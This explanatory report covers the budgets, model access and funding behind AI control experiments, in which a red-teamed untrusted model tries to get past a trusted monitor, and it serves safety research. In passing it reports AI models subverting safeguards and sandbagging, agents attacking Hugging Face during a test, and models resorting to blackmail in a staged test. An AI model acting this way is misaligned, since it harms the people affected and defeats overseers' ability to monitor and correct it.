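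A cost of $1 per run is realistic for short tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests agents on a shared set of benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. That paid for only one run of each task. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times, which it considers enough for statistically credible results, would have cost about $320,000.

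Costs vary widely around the average. In one sweep of agent set-ups, the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably improve performance. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. A red team can therefore save a lot of money by trying several scaffolds before the main runs.

Longer tasks make an experiment much more expensive. A full PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper. At $475 each, the 4,600 adversary runs in the budget above would total about $2.2 million, and the researchers' salaries would be a minor item. METR tested six models on speeding up a model's training and allowed up to $10,000 per run. If every run reached that limit, 3,000 clean runs would cost $30 million.

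Researchers have made ordinary benchmarks much cheaper by dropping most of the questions. One group cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about two percentage points. This works less well for agents, where the best method keeps only tasks of medium difficulty and reduces costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Dropping tasks is even less useful for control experiments, because these methods aim to preserve the ranking of models and because an error of two percentage points is 20 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

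OpenAI built a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the original. It halves the cost of the attempts by not running the agent's code, so it doesn't test whether the code reproduces the paper's results. A control team that shortened its tasks to save money would likewise learn less about the long tasks it cares about.

### Are experiments getting cheaper?

Running a model of a given ability is quickly getting cheaper, but the most capable models are getting more expensive to test. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

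The two trends are compatible because better results take more computation. In one example, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computation, so the best score costs ten times as much as before. The estimates for programming are weak. They rest on 13 data points, and the 90% interval for the annual fall in cost runs from a factor of 32 to a factor of 0.7, which would mean that costs rose.

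In a more recent Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 13 a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives their most striking example, in which answering a difficult science question at a set level of accuracy cost $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter on average, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. These figures assume that the user always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job.

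Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline than Epoch AI does. He fitted a price index to 21,024 posted prices, adjusting for each model's capability, and found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. He could not establish from his data whether the cost of a completed task had fallen. The index covers models across the whole market rather than only the cheapest at each capability level, which probably explains much of the difference.

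Zhu tracked the same models from month to month and found that their prices fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the savings came from new models. A team that has to repeat a control experiment with the same pair of models can't switch to newer ones, so it gets almost none of those savings. An open-weight trusted model is a partial exception, because the team can run it on newer hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, which would lower the cost of running an unchanged model by about a third a year.

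A team free to choose a new trusted model can save much more. GPT-3.5 was the trusted model in the first control paper. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022 and only seven cents by October 2024. However, the developer knows less about the new model.

The adversary usually has to be a frontier model, so its cost follows the less favourable trend. The price per million input tokens has fallen from $30 for GPT-4, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), to $4 for Opus 5.5 and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. But a task that takes a working day uses far more tokens than writing one of the short functions of 2023.

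A control team that waited a year might run today's experiment for a fraction of the price. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes the general case that the expense of running models may not last, because the price of a given capability falls so fast. But by then the adversary would be a generation behind the models that developers were deploying.

### What a student, a non-profit and a laboratory can afford

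The table compares three illustrative budgets for model use alone. The last two rows on failure rates give the lowest rate each budget could rule out if no run failed.

| | Student | Non-profit | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $2,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Different tasks | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs at $475 | 4 | 210 | 21,000 |
| Runs at $1 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Rate ruled out at $1 a run, if runs were independent | 1 in 670 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
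| Rate ruled out at $1 a run, with a ρ of 0.2 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 17,000 |

A laboratory can easily pay for the tokens. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $300,000 for 300,000 short runs equals about four minutes of spending, though the figure doesn't show how much compute a laboratory gives to safety research. Finding enough different tasks is harder. With a ρ of 0.2, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take at least 60,000 different tasks, however many times the laboratory ran each one.

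A non-profit can afford good experiments on short tasks, where staff are the main expense, but only about 200 runs on long tasks. When comparing two safeguards, that is just enough to tell a 10% rate from a 1% rate, which takes about 97 independent runs per safeguard, but not enough to tell 5% from 2%. Axios reports that tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build as larger tests use more compute, and that some evaluators also have less time and limited access to the models. Hugging Face says that academic groups and government AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits.

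A student can afford to compare two safeguards on short tasks if the difference between them is large. But a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model, which is more than the student's whole budget. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such costs are hardest on small academic groups when a study needs several models or benchmarks. A control experiment always needs at least two models.

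The cheapest useful work for a student is probably to test new trusted models on runs that someone else has paid for. Haiku 5.5 could review 3,000 finished runs for about $6. This is possible only if the original team publishes its full records, as Hugging Face urges evaluators to do, and only for safeguards that review finished work. If the overseer can interrupt a run, the interruption might change what the adversary does next, so the student would have to pay for new runs.

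## Who can get access to the models, and what kind of access is needed?

An outside team can usually get the access it needs to the trusted model but not to the untrusted one. Trusted models are older or smaller, and many are open-weight. The untrusted model should be one of the most capable models, and the team has to get it to play an adversary, which requires kinds of access that ordinary customers don't have. A team may therefore be unable to run an experiment even if it has enough money.

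### What each kind of access allows

Two months before the first control paper, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what outside researchers needed from closed models in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They divided access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and reading the answers), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and getting background material such as training data. They reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to see which kinds of access people used.

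According to Bucknall and Trager, sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, but it might not be for future models. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that only the most capable models show, because they couldn't get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs with stable versions, fine-tuning and "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

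Their list leaves out access to reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out its answer) and the time an evaluator gets with the model, both of which matter now. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes both. The table applies the two lists to control experiments.

| Access | What a control team can do with it |
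|---|---|
| Sampling through an API | Run both models and collect the results |
| Log-probabilities | See how suspicious the trusted model is, not only its verdict |
| Reasoning traces | Find out whether the adversary refused, misunderstood or held back |
| Versions without refusals, safety filters off | Get the adversary to accept its role |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out more of the adversary's ability, or train the trusted model to review |
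| Weights and internal activity | Look for signs of sandbagging, and keep a permanent copy |
| Model families | Vary the capability gap while keeping the training similar |
| Information about training | Check whether a model has already seen the tasks |
| Time and request volume | Complete enough runs and repeat the faulty ones |

The trusted model needs only modest access. Sampling is enough for it to review work, and log-probabilities make its reviews more informative. These are the logarithms of the chances the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose the model answers "flawed" or "sound" in one word, and would say "flawed" 30% of the time about a particular program. To estimate that 30% to within five percentage points by asking repeatedly, at 95% confidence, the team needs about

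n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323 requests

With access to log-probabilities, a single request is enough to get the probability of an answer. This works less well if the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote that time.

The red team needs much more access to the model that plays the adversary. It wants a version trained without refusals, which Charnock and colleagues call "helpful-only". It also wants the raw reasoning traces, since these can help show whether a poor result reflects a limit on the model's ability. If the developer hides the traces, the team can't test safeguards in which the trusted model reads the adversary's reasoning.

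Rate limits can rule out an experiment even when the model is suitable. An adversary that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 in each run uses 630 million tokens over 3,000 runs. If the developer allows 50,000 tokens a minute, the runs take almost nine days of continuous use. A team with a week of access couldn't finish them, let alone correct a mistake and start again.

### Three levels of access

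The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during training.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
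| Model | Sampling, reasoning traces, checkpoints, versions without refusals, filters switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full view of internal activity, fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data | How the company ran its own tests | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports |
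| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The last row is the paper's interpretation of the Code, and the paper acknowledges that others may read it differently. The paper also relied on public information, so some companies may give evaluators more access than it reports.

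Level 1 access would be enough for a control experiment in which the red team instructs the adversary through prompts. The red team needs Level 2 to fine-tune the adversary. Level 3 would help with sandbagging, but Charnock and colleagues found no case in which external evaluators had tried Level 3 access on a closed model.

Most outside researchers don't even have Level 1 access. They can use only the version sold to the public, where safety filters may hide some of the model's ability and rate limits may allow too few runs for a statistically significant result. Established evaluators have also had less access than the Code suggests. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

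Charnock and colleagues point out that one kind of access can partly make up for another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. Background information helps evaluators interpret their results sooner, but it loses much of its value if they have no time to read it. Neither would help a control team if the model meant to act as the adversary refuses to do so.

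### When researchers have an award but no permission

Several companies and public bodies give researchers free or discounted access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens after researchers receive it. The paper uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it for the intended research.

She collected the public terms of 15 access schemes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. AI companies ran six of them, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. A public agency ran one, and universities or groups of institutions ran three. Six of the ten gave credits for model use, two gave user accounts, and the others gave computing time or a mixture. She then had the terms coded in two separate passes with help from a language model.

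Both passes found only three hidden requirements for a researcher's institution across all ten schemes, though Lavinda had expected many. Nine schemes stated who could apply, but the terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used the access or what they achieved with it.

In eight or nine of the ten schemes, depending on the pass, the terms didn't clearly let researchers go from the award to the intended work without further action by the institution. This is the least reliable result, since the two passes agreed on only five schemes. The count also includes unclear cases, so it doesn't show that nine schemes prevent researchers from doing the work.

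Lavinda also describes her own experience at a US university that required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She had received a workspace with 25 seats and asked whether supervised students could use it with public scientific data. The system created a ticket, but she had no substantive answer after 18 days, and still none when the paper came out. Because this is a single case reported by a participant, it doesn't show how common such delays are.

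The study covers scientists in general, and a control team would probably find it harder to get permission, because its university would have to approve work in which a model tries to cause harm in a test environment. The team's credits would usually pay for the ordinary version of the model, so it would still have to deal with refusals and filters.

### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

The clearest public dispute over access in 2026 is about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

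Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made the case for such access. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from models that a company already uses internally. These risks depend partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by querying a model.

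On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four groups. Reinforcement learning in the table means training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Group | What it was to examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
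| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Even so, OpenAI promised the groups access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work required it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Few academics get comparable access.

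A second METR assessment was the planned work most like a control experiment. It would test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect dangerous behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that the assessment's scope was still under discussion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access unusually precisely. Transluce staff would see raw reasoning traces and transcripts from earlier training runs, and use a few models, including at least one internal-only model. They could request more access, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Transluce planned to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepted no compensation except computing power, equipment and workspace, and stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

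Critics thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff could discuss confidential matters freely only with employees OpenAI had approved. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

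Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of groups but objects that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It also quotes three safety researchers who saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI had recently dismissed them for allegedly sharing information improperly with outside collaborators, so they know the subject well but are not neutral.

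In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That report omits OpenAI's denial, which appears in Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

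The two accounts may be compatible, since the largest run is still only one run. Whether one run is enough depends on the questions Apollo set out to answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Records from one part of one model's training bear directly on the first question but reveal little about what models do once employees are using them.

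Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. But neither side had named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit on access was. As of 5 December, the talks were continuing and Apollo's final report had no date.

### Reasons for restricting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who test safety filters learn the filters' weaknesses, which would help an attacker if the information leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. People who work with several companies might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

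Access also takes up staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. But Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that companies can manage most of the risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and work on company premises. An API can provide some kinds of deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They conclude that Level 2 is clearly feasible today. However, none of them lists an affiliation with a frontier AI company, so they may underestimate the practical difficulties.

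Control experiments make the access problem harder because the red team asks for things that are among those a developer would least want to lose control of. It wants a highly capable model that doesn't refuse and has been trained to work against safeguards, along with a detailed description of those safeguards. A developer might reasonably allow this only on its own premises.

The best objection to the current arrangements is that a reassuring result is hard to interpret if the developer chooses the models, approves the evaluators and can remove evidence from the report. The evaluators may have found no problem, or they may have been unable to look in the right place. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this. Infobae reports that OpenAI could withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo could also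 explain publicly how the limits had affected its conclusions.

Outsiders can also review an experiment that the company runs itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* (November 2025) describes a case in which external assessors checked the methods and evidence behind OpenAI's claims, and suggests doing the same where direct testing is impractical. A reviewer of a control experiment could check the prompts, the records of the runs and the statistics. This is cheaper and safer than handing over the model, but the reviewer can't try an approach that the company's red team didn't think of.

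Governments have sometimes pushed for more outside scrutiny. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it presented its pilots partly as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. Neither the Code nor the Accord is designed for academic control research, so a university group has no obvious way to claim access under them.

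### What this means for the pair

Outsiders can experiment with a good trusted model and the best public model, but the developer may already be using a stronger model for its own research. Suppose an outside team's trusted model is 10 points below the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the developer's internal model is four months ahead of the public one. At the recent rate of progress, four months adds another 5 points. The developer's safeguards then have to cover a gap of 15 points, which is 50% larger than the gap in the experiment.

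The failure rate that outsiders measure is therefore probably lower than the rate the company would see in its own use, and refusals can lower the measured rate further. A high failure rate in an outside experiment is more informative than a low one, because if the public model often gets past the trusted model, the internal one probably would too.

Outsiders can still do much of the work that doesn't require the latest model, such as building test environments, measuring how well trusted models catch planted flaws, and working out the statistics in advance. A developer could then run its internal model in the outsiders' environment and let them inspect the records. The outsiders would have to rely on the developer to run the adversary properly, unless their own staff could watch or repeat a sample of the runs.

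Transluce's inside access doesn't fully solve the access problem for other researchers, because its terms let staff test at least one internal-only model but not publish results about it. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company will know more than the researchers who might build on the findings.

### Can open-weight models take their place?

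An open-weight model gives a team nearly every kind of access to the model itself. OpenAI notes that its open models show their full reasoning and that users can customise them. A red team can train the model further to reduce refusals, inspect its internals and run it as often as the team's hardware allows. The team may still know little about the training data, because developers can release weights without publishing the data.

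The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are weaker than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that they lag the frontier by about four months on average, or roughly 5 points on its index. A model that close to the frontier would still be a serious adversary, far stronger than the GPT-4 used in the first control paper.

But the average can be misleading for a particular pair of models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from mid-2026, scored 152.0. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 by February 2026, so closed models first passed GLM-5.2's score between about four and ten months before it came out. Claude Fable 5, released within a week of GLM-5.2, scored 10.5 points higher, which is about eight months of progress at the average rate. A team that used the four-month figure to choose its adversary would have expected half that gap.

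The real difference may be larger, since developers of open-weight models seem to optimise more for benchmarks. The lag is also measured from models with public scores, so any lead that companies have internally adds to it. If the best internal models are four months ahead of the public ones, an open-weight adversary with an average lag is eight months behind the models that most need testing.

A team can check whether an open-weight adversary is good enough for an experiment by also running a sample of the tasks with the best public closed model. If the two models complete the tasks and get past the overseer at similar rates, the open-weight model is a reasonable substitute. If the closed model does much better, the team knows roughly how much its main result understates the problem. The comparison is fair only if refusals don't lower the closed model's results.

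Even this substitute may not always be available. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that developers should not release the weights of frontier models. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it, and others can remove its safety training cheaply. The same freedom makes open weights useful to a red team. Toh and Jain also report that a 2024 US government review found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended preparing to act as capabilities grew.

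Their preprint, from a small foundation, proposes three tiers of access. Safety research would fall in the middle tier, where models are deliberately below the frontier, while auditors and red-teamers would also get controlled access to the top tier. Which models a control researcher could use as the adversary would then depend on whether a regulator counted the work as research or red-teaming.

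## How much safety research depends on frontier models, and what should funders do?

Most published safety research has not needed a frontier model, though control research has needed one more often than other kinds. This favours funding reusable tests and trained teams first, and reserving money to run the tests on new models as they come out. The case changes if dangerous models are only months away.

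### The dispute over frontier models

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) made the case for safety research on frontier models. It argued that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes because of sudden, unpredicted changes. It said some problems might appear only once models understand their place in the world or can deceive people. Anthropic gave the need for this research as a major reason for its existence, since the work requires an organisation that can handle large models and puts safety first.

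Sam Altman made a related argument the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that it was a mistake to treat safety and capability as separate, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capability.

Critics reply that theory and small models are enough for much of the important work, and that stronger models mainly create new dangers. Some see the companies' argument as an excuse to build profitable products. The companies benefit from this argument, which is a reason to check it against evidence but doesn't make it wrong.

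Safety researchers who need to study frontier models don't necessarily need to build them. If developers gave outsiders good access, these researchers could study the strongest models without working for a company that races to make them. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier.

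People disagree partly because "frontier" is ambiguous. An experiment may need a certain level of ability, or it may need whichever model is strongest at the time. The experiments in the first control paper needed an adversary about as good as GPT-4. In 2023 only frontier models were that good, but several open-weight models are now well above that level. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards would hold against its newest model has to test that model, and repeat the test whenever it develops a newer one.

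If an experiment only needs a model with a certain level of ability, researchers without frontier access can run it later, when open-weight models reach that level. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. A six-month delay matters little for a method that people will use for years, but it takes up half the useful life of a failure rate that will be out of date in a year.

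### A test of the dispute on 521 papers and posts

A study published online in 2026 compared the two positions with the research record. It covered 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored how far each one's central result depended on frontier models, based on the text, the publication date, the models used in the work and information about the best model of the time. It could score 477 of them.

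| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The central result needed no AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the result also held below the frontier | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required frontier ability or access | 13 | 2.7% |

A paper did not get a 4 just for using a frontier model. A study of models that resorted to blackmail in a staged test included some of the strongest models of 2025, but it got a 3 because weaker models also resorted to blackmail. A paper on training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before answering got a 4 because no weaker model in the paper showed the result. A mathematical paper defining reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted) got a 1.

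Scores varied a lot by field. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Evaluations and benchmarks mostly scored 3. Control and monitoring had the highest proportion of frontier-dependent papers, at 8.9%. The author attributes this to the difficulty of validating safeguards against a model too weak to get past any of them. A weak adversary causes the same problem in a control experiment.

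Even so, about nine in ten control papers did not depend on frontier models. The 8.9% figure is rough because only 13 papers across all fields were frontier-dependent. No more than a handful of those can be control papers, so reclassifying one or two would change the percentage noticeably.

The results over time fit the argument that 2023 was a turning point. In 2019–2022, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2, meaning they needed no frontier model. The share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and stayed between 61.3% and 64.8% through 2025, even though models improved greatly. Chat models that could follow instructions seem to have made many new experiments possible at once. Later models improved these experiments without making the field more dependent on frontier models.

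The share of papers that strictly required a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. The 2025 figure represents five of 268 papers, so the trend is weak evidence.

Citations give the companies' position more support. Seven of the 96 most cited contributions (7.3%) were frontier-dependent. That is more than half of the 13 frontier-dependent papers, although the most cited group makes up only a fifth of the dataset. Papers with a frontier company affiliation made up 52.0% of the most cited work, compared with 36.3% of all work. Frontier access may lead to more important research, or well-known companies may attract more citations.

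### How far the study can be trusted

A language model assigned the scores, and the author has checked only ten of them by hand. Five matched. In the other five, one score was 2 and the other was 3, and the model gave the higher score in four of them. The share that scored 3, 32.9%, is therefore probably too high.

The check is almost no help in judging whether the 2.7% is accurate. If 2.7% of papers are frontier-dependent, a random ten have a 76% chance of including none, and none of the five disagreements involved a 4. Another test is more reassuring. The author had the model score the same 100 papers under three versions of the instructions, one of them written to favour the companies' position. The model gave 5% of the papers a 4 under that version and none under the other two.

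A more serious problem is that the dataset can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where frontier-dependent research is most likely to be. It also leaves out research that people didn't do because they lacked access. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that some researchers had dropped projects for this reason.

Counting published papers could greatly understate how much safety research depends on frontier models. Suppose researchers have 600 good ideas, 100 of which need a frontier model, and lack of access stops 90 of those. If all the others are published, only 10 of the 510 papers, or 2%, will be frontier-dependent. A reader might conclude that frontier access hardly matters, although one in six of the original ideas needed it.

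The scores also apply to a paper's central result, which for a control paper is often a method. Researchers can show that a method works with a pair of older models without showing how often it would fail with newer ones. So the study is fairly good evidence that outsiders can develop methods without frontier models, but it provides little evidence about whether they can measure the safety of a current system.

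Of 330 papers that used identifiable models, 64.2% combined open and closed models and 25.8% used only open-weight ones. Among the most cited papers, 72.0% combined the two and 12.9% used only open-weight models. Very few papers in either group relied only on a company's internal models. These figures give some support for funders giving grantees access to several models of different kinds instead of one expensive model. However, larger teams can afford more models and also tend to be cited more, which may explain the correlation.

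### How funders' calls followed capability

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has changed what it asks for as models have improved. In October 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, it invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million per project over two years. The topics included interpretability, honesty and better ways for people to supervise models. It did not request experiments in which one capable model opposes another, which few researchers could have carried out then.

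In November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 came out, the funder asked for benchmarks of language-model agents on consequential real-world tasks. It wanted to find out whether and when such agents could affect the world on a very large scale. In February 2025 it opened a much larger call for technical safety research, planning to spend about $40 million over five months. This time the topics included control evaluations, 14 months after the first control paper came out.

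The UK AI Security Institute followed in July 2025 with the Alignment Project, which started with about £15 million. By 20 February 2026 its funding had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That day the project awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for the summer.

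The department gave two main reasons for the spending: without progress on alignment, more powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control, and it expects alignment research to build public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. The second reason is about economic growth as much as safety, and it might lead a government to prefer research that reassures the public over research that finds problems.

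Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that grantees also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. That would help a new control team, which needs people who know how to run such experiments as well as money. If the £27 million went entirely to the 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average, which would pay for several comparisons of two safeguards on short tasks, at about $107,000 per comparison, but not for many runs on tasks that take days.

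The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that no single organisation will solve the hardest problems and that independent teams need to test different assumptions. Company money makes more work possible, but a team that tests safeguards on OpenAI's models with a grant partly paid for by OpenAI is less independent than one with only public money, even if the company has no say in the results.

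These dates fit the idea that funders respond to what models can do, but they don't prove it. The number of safety researchers and the money available grew over the same years, and either could explain why later calls were larger and covered more topics.

The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its announcement to its first awards. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier advances nearly 9 points in that time, about the gap between the trusted and untrusted models in a typical pair. An applicant who named the strongest public model as the adversary in July 2025 would probably have had to choose another before the money arrived.

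### What laboratories spend on safety

AI companies have far more computing power than grant-makers can buy, so funders need to know how much of it goes to safety. Anthropic has published one of the few figures. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work, which includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% for research led by AI agents.

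The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Safety research can therefore have a low share of compute but a much higher share of staff. For instance, a control experiment on short tasks costs far more in salaries than in model use.

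One week is a small sample, particularly for a company whose compute use depends on whether a large training run is under way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures and expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. The 6% is the company's own estimate, which outsiders have not yet checked, and it doesn't show how much went to control.

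The percentage of compute that goes to safety also depends on what the total includes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, economist Li Gan (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety's share rises to 9% if the total includes only research compute. Two companies with the same allocation could therefore publish figures that differ by almost a factor of two, just because one left out the compute that serves its customers.

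Even a small share is a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million. The whole Alignment Project, at roughly $36 million, would cover about 11 days of spending at that rate.

Gan mentions two much higher benchmarks. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Neither is directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because the 2024 proposal covers budgets, including salaries, and OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed stock of compute. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the original stock would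 be about 1% of its total four years later.

Any such figure depends on where a company draws the line between safety and capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want a definition for limiting capability research, so they would rather count some safety work as capability than let companies relabel capability work as safety. A funder looking for neglected safety work might well prefer to count some capability work as safety than to overlook safety work.

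Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job, classify the jobs and publish the totals. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. If they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. Such auditing could show that a company had sharply cut its capability research, but it would be much less useful for telling whether safety's share was 4% or 8%.

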